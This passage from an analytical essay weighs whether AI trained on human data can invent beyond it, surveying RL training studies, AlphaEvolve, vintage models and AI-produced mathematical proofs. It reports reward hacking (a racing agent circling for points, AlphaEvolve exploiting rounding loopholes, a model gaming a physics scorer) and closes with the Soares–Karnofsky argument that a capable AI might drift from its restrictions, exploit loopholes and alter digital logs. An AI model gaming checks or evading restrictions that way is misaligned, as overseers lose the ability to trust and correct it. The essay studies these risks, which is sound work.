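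In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that getting better at single steps can amount to gaining a new ability. If a problem has five steps and a model gets each right 30 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24 percent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises its success on each step to 70 percent, it solves the problem about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵). The researchers trained models only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on problems that needed two to five operations. The models' success on single operations was a good predictor of their success on the longer problems. Training also made the models worse at some problems, because it rewards average performance across all problems.

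They count a problem as beyond a model if it fails in all of 128 attempts. But a model that solves a problem in 0.24 percent of attempts has about a 27 percent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 92 percent chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues could therefore argue that an ability counted as new under this test was already there and needed more attempts to show up.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided some of this ambiguity by building an artificial language in which they could check every step. They taught a small transformer to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. They then gave it long strings to reduce to a single letter, and rewarded it only when that letter was correct. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts each. After outcome-based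 training, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine rules into shortcuts that its earlier training did not contain. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" into "a" in one step.

The shortcuts also appeared in a language model with 4 billion parameters, which the researchers trained to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. Before this training, it had rarely solved any of them even in 1,024 attempts. On seven of nine test circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that it had never needed in training. But in both experiments, the hard problems were hard mainly because solving them one step at a time would exceed the token limit. With more tokens, the original models might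 have solved many of them the long way. Training gave them a shorter procedure, but it may not have let them solve anything they couldn't have solved with more tokens.

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis describes a language model as a collection of problem-solving routines with blanks to fill in, and argues that only gradient descent can add new routines. Outcome-based training also uses gradient descent, so on his account it could build routines that no human text contained. Abdulsalam and colleagues seem to have observed this on a small scale.

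The studies that found only sharpening describe typical training of fairly small models reasonably well. Yang found somewhat more new solutions in the larger models, but much of the difference came from how the answers were graded, so the results may not extend to the largest systems. A starting model has to come close enough to a solution for training to reinforce it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes moving the boundary by ordering the problems a model trains on.

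Even if outcome-based training only made a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, it could still find unfamiliar solutions. The AlphaGo network trained to imitate human players gave move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000, so in 10,000 attempts it had about a 63 percent chance of playing the move at least once. By the standard of pass@k, which credits a model if any of its k attempts is correct, the network could already play the move. But it had no way to tell that move 37 was better than its other attempts. Researchers using pass@k already know which answer is correct, whereas an inventor has to find out, so much of the work of inventing is checking.

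### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) shows how much search can achieve without retraining its language models. It keeps a collection of programs that solve a given problem. The language models read some of the better programs and propose changes, a checker runs and scores the new versions, and the best of these join the collection. Later proposals build on earlier discoveries because the examples in the models' prompts improve.

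One of AlphaEvolve's results is a method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method taught in school needs 64 multiplications for two four-by-four matrices. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice reduces 64 to 49. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 and works for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's developers also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

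Later that year, the mathematicians Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and again improved on some of the best known results. The company Sakana AI reported that its similar system, ShinkaEvolve, found a record arrangement of circles packed into a square after testing only about 150 programs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of search with outcome-based training, so the model keeps learning while it works on a single problem.

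These results are evidence against the sceptic's conclusion (c), at least for a model connected to a checker. The language models had learned largely from human text, yet the systems built on them found better solutions than any that people had published. The sceptic can correctly reply that the checker supplied what the text lacked, but in doing so grants most of what premise (1) requires. The results cover only problems for which someone can write a reliable scoring program, such as an engineering problem with a good simulator. Finding a better theory of gravity may not be such a problem. Many of the improvements were also small.

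### When the checker is wrong

Strange results are easy to get from a flawed checker. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for the game's score, assuming that a high score required a fast race. The boat circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent higher than human players did on average. Hardly any human racer would have tried this, but it doesn't count as an unfamiliar solution because the boat did not win the race.

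Search makes small flaws in the simulator important. Suppose one plate in 10,000 meets the engineer's target, and her simulator passes it but also wrongly passes one in every 1,000 bad plates. Out of 10,000 proposals, it will pass about ten bad plates along with the good one. If she then trains the AI on whatever passed, she mostly teaches it to exploit the simulator's errors. For example, it might learn to draw channels so thin that the simulator's grid misses the walls and the simulated coolant flows without friction. People seldom draw such channels, so nobody may have noticed the error.

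Researchers have run into this problem repeatedly. Georgiev and colleagues had to design their checkers carefully because AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes such as generous allowances for rounding. When Yang rewarded a model for describing the physics of a problem correctly, it learned to game the scorer, so Yang could not measure its real progress. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with training a model on its own successful attempts. The simpler method improved faster at first but stalled while the model kept taking many invalid steps. An attempt can reach the correct answer letter despite an invalid step, and imitating the whole attempt reinforces that step too. GRPO discourages steps that are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, and the model it trained took far fewer invalid steps.

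An odd-looking design is therefore weak evidence of invention until someone has tested it in a way the AI did not train on, as the engineer can do by building the plate. A trick that exploits a flaw in her simulator does not necessarily make the AI less reliable elsewhere, though it might.

### Experience and physical experiments

Silver and the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data can't be enough. They expect useful human data to run out, and they say existing data can't contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs because these lie outside what people have so far understood. They suggest that an AI trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics but not quantum mechanics.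 In their view, people moved from each way of thinking to the next by testing ideas against the world, and AI systems will have to do the same.

Silver and Sutton's example of success is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more through outcome-based training. AlphaProof went far beyond its human examples, but it didn't need new observations to do so, because everything it proved already followed from the axioms. Silver and Sutton use "experience" for both proof attempts and laboratory tests, although only laboratory tests can supply facts missing from the data. By the data processing inequality, reasoning alone can't supply those facts.

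The difference matters most for physical technologies that do not exist yet. *Molecular manufacturing* is the proposal to build objects by positioning molecules precisely with tiny machines. The engineer Eric Drexler worked it out in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992), but nobody has built such a system. People who think a superintelligence could design one with few experiments can point out that the relevant physics is known. In 1929, the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. On this view, existing data determine the answer, and an AI needs only enough computation and good enough methods to find it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that orders proteins through the mail and has someone mix them into a first crude factory.

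However, exact calculation quickly becomes impossible as particles are added. To describe 50 quantum particles that can each be in two states, a computer needs about 10¹⁵ numbers, and each further particle doubles the total. Chemists use approximations, but small errors can matter a great deal. A typical reaction needs roughly 50 to 100 kilojoules per mole to start, and at room temperature an error of about 6 kilojoules per mole changes its predicted speed tenfold. A designer also cannot work out from physical laws alone which impurities are on a particular surface. Although they knew the same physics, Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argued in public for years about whether molecular machines could place atoms as Drexler proposed. Smalley thought the machines' own parts would get in the way and stick to the atoms, while Drexler pointed out that the molecular machinery in cells already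 builds proteins.

AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had measured over several decades. Physics determines how a protein folds in principle, but AlphaFold did not work the shapes out from physical laws alone. It can now predict the shapes of many proteins that nobody has measured, often about as accurately as an experiment would. The existing data was enough for those predictions, but only because scientists had already done so many experiments. No comparable collection exists for molecular factories.

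Better reasoning could save years of testing. If one design in 10,000 works and each test takes a week, an engineer can expect to need about 192 years of tests. If a simulator improves the odds to one in 100, she needs about two years, or a few weeks with 50 test rigs. But Silver and Sutton suggest that the time physical experiments take may act as a natural brake on AI progress, since a new drug still has to go through trials however well an AI designed it.

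How much the need for testing slows an AI depends on how reliable its predictions can become without tests. Suppose a molecular factory needs a hundred parts or reactions to work, each independently of the others. If the AI can be 99 percent sure of each, the first attempt has about a 37 percent chance of success. At 99.9 percent, the chance rises to about 90 percent. A design that allows for failures, with spare parts or several possible reactions, could succeed with less certainty about each. Yudkowsky's scenario requires this kind of confidence about chemistry that no one has tried. Physics doesn't rule that out, but neither AlphaGo nor AlphaEvolve is evidence for it, since both could easily test their ideas thousands of times.

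## Tests of whether AI systems invent beyond their training data

When an AI gives its users a solution they have never seen, it may have invented the solution or read it somewhere. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these problems on a website, replied that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. GPT-5 was useful for searching the literature, but it did not invent these solutions.

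### What a test has to rule out

A test of invention must show that the system did not get its solution from its training data, its users or a document it could look up. The solution must also be correct, previously unpublished and more than a minor extension of what people already knew.

Suppose the engineer's AI proposes a cold plate with channels like the veins of a leaf. She can build the plate to see whether it works, and a patent search may show that someone has already designed it. It is harder to tell how large a step the AI took. If last year's journals described leaf-vein channels in a car radiator, a designer who read about them might quickly have had the same idea.

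Most announcements by AI companies leave these questions open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarises the objections that the mathematician Terence Tao raised in a 2026 lecture. Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate. They often don't disclose what the attempts cost or how much help mathematicians gave, and it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

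OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, puts the cost of finding its ten solutions at roughly $2,000. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, so the $2,000 covers only the attempts that worked. OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it failed to solve, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

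### Withholding a discovery from the training data

Ruthenis described a test that avoids some of these problems. Researchers choose two dates, train an AI on everything people wrote before the first, and ask it for discoveries that people made between the two. The AI cannot have read about those discoveries, so any that it makes are its own.

Ruthenis doubted that the test would settle much. If the dates are close together, people had already done most of the thinking by the first one, and the discovery may only require combining a result from physics with a fact from biology. Few people know both fields well, so a biologist might have to work out the physics from scratch, which would be real science, whereas an AI that has read everything can simply combine the two. If the dates are far apart, say 1940 and 2020, the discoveries require long chains of new concepts that almost no human could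 produce, so an AI that failed might still be generally intelligent, and he thought one that passed would already be dangerous. There may be a suitable interval in between, but he did not know how to find it.

His objection is strongest against using the test to detect general intelligence, which he considers all-or-nothing. The test is more useful against the sceptic's conclusion (c), that a model trained on human data cannot find solutions better than any human one. An AI that combines physics and biology in a way nobody had thought of has found a new solution, however short the step was. Researchers could also try many intervals and record how quickly success falls as the interval lengthens. They could also compare discoveries by how many people had looked for each one and how long they took.

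A commenter suggested removing a subject from the training data instead of a time period. Researchers could filter out everything about complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, then give the AI the problems that led people to develop the field and see whether it reinvents it. This would give researchers more control over the size of the gap, although a well-established field leaves traces in many texts that never name it.

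Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

The 1911 cut-off makes the test easier than it looks. Einstein published his principle about gravity and acceleration in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. An AI trained on texts up to 1911 could therefore have read about the step that Zahavy thinks language models cannot take, and would only have to derive the rest. A cut-off at the end of 1906 would test whether the AI could do both.

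Other discoveries depended on measurements nobody had made by the cut-off date, and by the data processing inequality, no amount of reasoning could replace them. A fair test might let the AI ask for experiments, with a person supplying the results of any that scientists of the time could have carried out.

A simpler method is to disguise a discovery that the model may already know. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark results as puzzles without their technical terms and asks models to solve them. This makes memory less useful but does not rule it out, because a model may recognise a problem from its structure. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested using a discovery too recent for the model to have read about. He also wanted to see whether the model would start asking the right questions, which is a different skill from answering them.

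### Models that have read only old texts

By 2026, researchers had begun to train the kind of model that tests by date require. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call these "vintage" models in *Introducing talkie*, using a term from Owain Evans. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

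One language model was built with no information from after 1930. Its makers measured how surprising short newspaper descriptions of historical events from different decades were to the model. Others asked it about the future. It described a second world war as doubtful and 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks…* (2026). These questions test forecasting more than invention. A model that imitates the writers of 1930 will also tend to forecast as they did, so its answers are weak evidence of what it could work out.

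Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis is closer to Hassabis's test. Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics on its own. The model has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*. Failure by a model this small would be weak evidence, because a model of that size would probably struggle with research-level physics even if it had been trained on modern textbooks.

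To compare talkie with a modern model, its makers trained a twin on modern text, using the same design and the same amount of computation. If the twin can solve a kind of problem that talkie can't, the likely reason is the text missing from talkie's training. If both fail, they may be too small. Vintage models are hard to make much larger because the supply of old text is limited, while leading models now learn from many trillions of tokens.

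It is also hard to keep later knowledge out of training. A misdated scan or a modern editor's preface can reveal a discovery. Talkie's makers taught its chat version to follow instructions using examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, which pose little risk. But talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* describes a further stage of training in which another language model judged its answers. If that judge was trained on modern texts, its judgments can pass some modern knowledge on to talkie. The base model, which did not go through this stage, is the better choice for a test of invention.

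### Problems that nobody has solved

Researchers can avoid the difficulties of recreating the past by using problems whose solutions are not yet public. In First Proof, eleven mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research that they had already solved with short, unpublished proofs. Every problem therefore had a known solution that was not available to any model.

In the first round, AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable. In the second round, thirty referees judged 39 submissions from four AI systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The proofs were fairly short steps by Ruthenis's standard, because experts had just solved the same problems. Checking was also slow, since two or three people had to read each proof.

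Adamczewski, of the research institute Epoch AI, and Bloom used problems that nobody had solved. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. He had earlier criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress. Many of those that AI systems had solved were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

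To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. The models had no human help or internet access, but they could use mathematical software and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models tested, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none. Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but Epoch AI did not count it because the disproof cost $405.

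Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with a larger budget. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. Astra succeeded every time on two of the five, in two of four attempts on another, and in one of three attempts on each of the last two. It tried 56 of the remaining conjectures about three times each and never succeeded.

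Those failures do not show that Astra cannot resolve the 56 conjectures. If it has a one-in-three chance of resolving a conjecture on each attempt, it will fail three times in a row about 30 percent of the time. It may also have found arguments that it could not translate into Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026, the proof was 18 pages long, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them by a single release from OpenAI.

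### What the Erdős solutions look like

The oldest question among Astra's five results is one that Erdős asked in 1931. Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different total. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 have the same property, and the largest of them is 7 rather than 8. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest number can be in a set of n positive whole numbers with this property. The powers of two give 0.5 × 2ⁿ, and the best earlier construction gave about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like if n is large enough.

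Its proof builds a series of matrices and turns them into sets of numbers. Bloom found the argument more natural when he rewrote it using lattices, which are regular grids of points. Matrices and lattices are both standard tools, but nobody had used them to settle this question.

Another of the five concerns trees, which are connected networks without loops. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that a network with n points must contain every tree with k points if it has more than (k − 2)n/2 links. If k is 3, the only tree is a path through three points. Ten points can have five links that don't touch each other, but a sixth link must share a point with another, which creates such a path.

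Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. Suppose the network has m links. Write its points in some order and count the links at the first point in the list. There are n! possible orders, and the counts for all of them add up to 2m(n − 1)!, because each link has two ends and each end comes first in (n − 1)! orders. Astra then showed, by building up the tree step by step, that if the network does not contain the tree, this total is at most (k − 2)n!. So

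2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!,

and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A network with more links than that must contain the tree.

Astra proved this conjecture by counting the same things in two ways, a method mathematics students learn, but it used the method in an unfamiliar way. Mathematicians had settled many special cases, but the full conjecture had gone unproved for more than sixty years. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to existing methods, which everyone happened to miss, may be enough to solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell such a change from an important new idea. They consider the hardest of the five proofs to be another one, about how many links a network can have before it must contain a given pattern, and they do not yet know how it relates to earlier work.

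### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents, all running on an unreleased model, had proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In such a breakdown, the flow's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether this could happen, and the question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the proof by far the most important from an AI so far, if it holds up.

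The agents began with easier problems, and nearly 100 of them worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The larger group then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the Navier–Stokes work alone produced about 130 billion tokens, half as much text as talkie's training set. The solution is a vortex that shrinks and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as the official problem statement allows.

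Lean was available to check proofs, but it only confirms that code proves the formal statement at the top of the file, so people still have to check that the statement expresses the problem they care about. In an earlier project, an AI system resolved nine formal statements based on Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the underlying problems as unambiguously solved. For Navier–Stokes, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found in October that the Lean code and OpenAI's paper contain different proofs, though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI answered that its models may have found two proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

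It is less clear how much of the idea came from the AI. OpenAI had heard a rumour on 1 September that two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had solved a related problem about the Euler equations. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the two later alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI accepts that they solved the Euler problem first. Even a rumour of success can help a search by suggesting that a solution is within reach and worth paying for. The Navier–Stokes result is therefore good evidence that AI agents can complete a very hard proof, but weaker evidence that they conceived it without human help.

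### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This time it disclosed how many problems the model had attempted, roughly 4,000, and it published the results it considered significant. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give the model's success rate, because one family can contain several solutions and OpenAI left out results it considered minor.

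Many, but not all, of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three papers because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers for years?*. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings. A mathematician writing in Information Age describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have rejected it.

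The problems in FrontierMath Erdős provide an outside check on at least part of OpenAI's release, which included solutions to many of them. Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty in August, two months before OpenAI published, so the company could not have filled the list with easy targets after the fact. The check does not cover the hundreds of results in other fields, where experts will need much longer to judge what is new.

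### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, makes mathematical sense without approximations. A committee of five physicists checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

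The proof seems to carry a known method much further. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten, who helped formulate the official problem, says that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. In his view, there were too few people to carry out Balaban's plan. The other half of the problem is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten sees no comparable starting point for that half and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

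On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day and found every step valid. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* adds that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Confirming that should be much easier than checking the proof, since mathematicians can state the hypothesis in a few lines. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was 98 or 99 percent confident in the proof.

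Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me". He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out. If the proof holds, some of its central ideas came from an AI, but nobody can yet say whether Claude would have found a workable approach without him. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had shared a 900-page draft proof with colleagues months earlier, and mathematicians are still checking it.

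The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger result on Navier–Stokes, in which the flow breaks down with no outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

### Whether the AI only recombined known ideas

A sceptic can accept all of these proofs and still argue that the AI systems only recombined known ideas. Ruthenis made this objection before the proofs appeared. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, he described everything that the language models of 2023 did as "'just' interpolation", meaning that they adapted in ways they had already learned. He also observed that these models contain nearly every concept people have written down, so it is very hard to think of a problem for which they lack a ready-made method.

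This objection would also rule out most human mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas and techniques, even when the arrangement is new. If combining existing ideas disqualifies Astra's proof of the 1962 conjecture, it would also disqualify the same proof by a human mathematician, who would have become famous for it.

Saying that a proof "only" combines known techniques also understates how hard it is to find the right sequence of them. If a proof has 20 steps and a mathematician knows 1,000 techniques that might apply at each one, there are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, and almost all of them lead nowhere. Knowing the techniques is easy by comparison, since every expert in the field knew how to count things in two ways.

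AI can sometimes change a field by combining existing ideas in a new way. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI proof that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems. Specialists had apparently not thought to look there, so the proof is one of the better candidates, outside games, for a solution unfamiliar to humans.

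Ruthenis could still object that no AI has invented the kind of concept that starts a field. The Riemann hypothesis may provide evidence on this. In March 2026, Tao said mathematicians prize such problems because they expect a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Once people understand Alpöge's proof, they can see whether it contains either, or whether it solved the problem through an enormous amount of ordinary work. If an AI soon solved the second half of the Yang–Mills problem, where Witten sees nothing to build on, this objection would be much harder to maintain.

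None of these results measures whether an AI can decide which problems are worth solving, which is closer to what Wolf wanted to test. In every case, people had chosen the problem, and often many others had spent decades explaining why it mattered. An AI that proves a long theorem must still have some skill at posing questions, because it has to find many intermediate statements to prove. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds it harder to discover what the crucial intermediate statements should be than to prove them.

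### What remains of the sceptic's conclusion

Conclusion (c), that AI systems that began by learning from human text cannot find solutions better than any human one, is false as a general claim in mathematics. Astra's five Erdős results are the clearest counterexamples, because Bloom fixed the list of problems in advance, Epoch AI reported the failures and the costs, and Lean checked the proofs. The results count against (c) even if they were recombinations, because humans had only incomplete solutions to these problems.

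Theorems follow from textbook axioms through many steps, so the results do not show that the training data lacked anything the proofs needed. They therefore do not address the sceptic's strongest case, a solution that depends on observations nobody has made.

They also support premise (1) of the first argument more than premise (3). They show that AI systems can provide solutions people had not found, which is what we want from a general mind. But counting links in two ways, or finishing Balaban's programme, required a system to apply learned patterns, which people already valued, with more persistence or in an unexpected place. A system can do this even if there are some patterns it cannot depart from.

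The evidence doesn't refute Millidge's narrower version of the sceptic's argument either, because his version covers only next-word prediction. Today's leading models have also had outcome-based training, and Astra could test its Lean proofs as it worked. Talkie's base model is the right kind of system for testing his version, because it has learned only to predict old text. It would need to be much larger before anyone could expect it to find a theorem from 1950, and the researchers would have to avoid training it on the theorems it got right.

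## Whether invention requires the freedom to override trained restrictions

To design a better cold plate, the engineer's AI may have to give up straight channels, but we can't infer from this whether it would also give up its rule about the pump. Premises (3) and (4) connect the two, and Soares has defended the connection in the most detail. He and Karnofsky debated it at length in late 2022. Karnofsky's summary, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, describes both positions, and Soares broadly endorsed the description of his.

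Both men agreed that an AI is dangerous if it is able to disempower humanity, pursues instrumental goals and does not reliably avoid plainly harmful acts, such as designing and releasing a biological weapon. Avoiding such acts is a modest requirement, since an AI could meet it without sharing human values in any detail. But Karnofsky could not state a rule that separates these acts from acceptable ones. Making a poisonous but useful chemical may be fine in one situation and terrible in another. An AI would probably have to learn the difference from examples, as premise (4) assumes.

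Karnofsky and Soares also agreed that ambitious outcome-based training would probably make a powerful AI dangerous. Rewarding an AI for results no human could achieve pushes it towards instrumental goals. Punishing it for harm teaches it to avoid only the harm its overseers can see. Karnofsky therefore proposed much gentler training, to find out whether Soares would still expect danger.

### An AI that imitates Alice

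In Karnofsky's proposal, developers train a language model about a thousand times as large as GPT-3 to predict text, then use about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly as one alignment researcher would. Soares accepted that a perfect imitation of her wouldn't release a biological weapon, because she never would. But the AI has to continue her research beyond anything in its data, well enough to solve most of the alignment problem on its own.

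Alice studies neural networks by working out what each unit, or neuron, does. The two men pictured the AI as a collection of small pattern-matchers, with training giving more weight to the ones that predict well. Early in training, simple patterns are enough, such as that Alice's favourite colour is blue, or that she starts on another neuron when she finishes one.

Suppose Alice has now decoded every neuron in a network and has to work out how they fit together. Nobody has done this before, and her plan gives her little guidance. An AI that had learned only simple patterns would do something that looks like her work but makes no progress, such as decoding the first neuron again.

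Soares argues that to predict what Alice really does next, the AI needs to learn patterns that help with almost any unfamiliar problem. Alice gets an overview of the problem and how it fits her larger aim, gathers knowledge that will be useful whatever happens next, and looks for obstacles and removes them. These research habits are small-scale instrumental goals. People act this way constantly, so the training data contain many examples, and what an AI learns from them applies far beyond the original cases.

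Soares emphasises the habit of reconsidering one's aims. Good researchers keep asking what they are trying to do and why. Sometimes the answer changes only the research plan, but it can also change the aim, as when someone who always thought she cared about one thing realises she cares about another. Karnofsky was partly sympathetic to the view that these two kinds of change are hard to separate. In Soares's account, the AI only has to develop new concepts and ways of thinking, as people often do in research, and need not rewrite its own code. After many such changes, the AI could have aims that nobody chose, and its habit of removing obstacles would then serve those aims. He adds that developers cannot simply switch these habits off, because the AI needs them to make any progress beyond its training.

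### Why the avoidance of harm might not keep up

The AI would also learn from Alice's example to avoid harm, but Soares expects it to learn this more slowly and less reliably. One reason is that her behaviour has more than one explanation. Alice does not murder people to pay for her research, but an AI can predict this without learning that she is decent. Someone who secretly wanted to conquer the world would not commit such murders either, because they would be a poor way to achieve that goal.

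Suppose that in each situation, a decent Alice has a 0.99 probability of behaving as the records show, and a selfish but prudent Alice has a 0.98 probability. Records of 100 situations would then raise the odds that she is decent by a factor of only about 2.8, or (0.99/0.98)¹⁰⁰. Now suppose she once turned down a safe chance to seize power, and a selfish Alice would turn it down only one time in a hundred. That record would raise the odds by a factor of 99, but few people ever get such a chance.

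Soares argues that even if Alice wrote down her private thoughts, the AI could read them and still go wrong. It might decide that she is inconsistent and that with more reflection she would turn out to be selfish. He admits that this particular mistake is implausible and offers it only as an example of the kind he expects.

Soares also argues that the AI will learn both its research habits and its avoidance of harm imperfectly, but will have more opportunity to correct its research habits. In a new situation, a flawed research habit makes the work stall, so the AI can notice the flaw and correct it. A flaw in its avoidance of harm need not disrupt the work. If the engineer's AI misunderstands a coolant, for example, the chip overheats. But if it learned the rule against altering test records as a rule about paper notebooks, it might change a digital log without making the chip overheat. Restrictions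 also get in the way of many goals, so an AI that found a loophole would often do better at its task and would have no reason to close it.

This argument is more convincing than premise (3) because it requires only a difference in how errors get corrected, not a special faculty that can break any pattern. But people can supply some of the missing corrections. The engineer can compare the digital log with an independent record, then train the AI not to alter either. This works as long as she can recognise the harm and correct it before it becomes serious. Soares worries about research so advanced that people can no longer do that.

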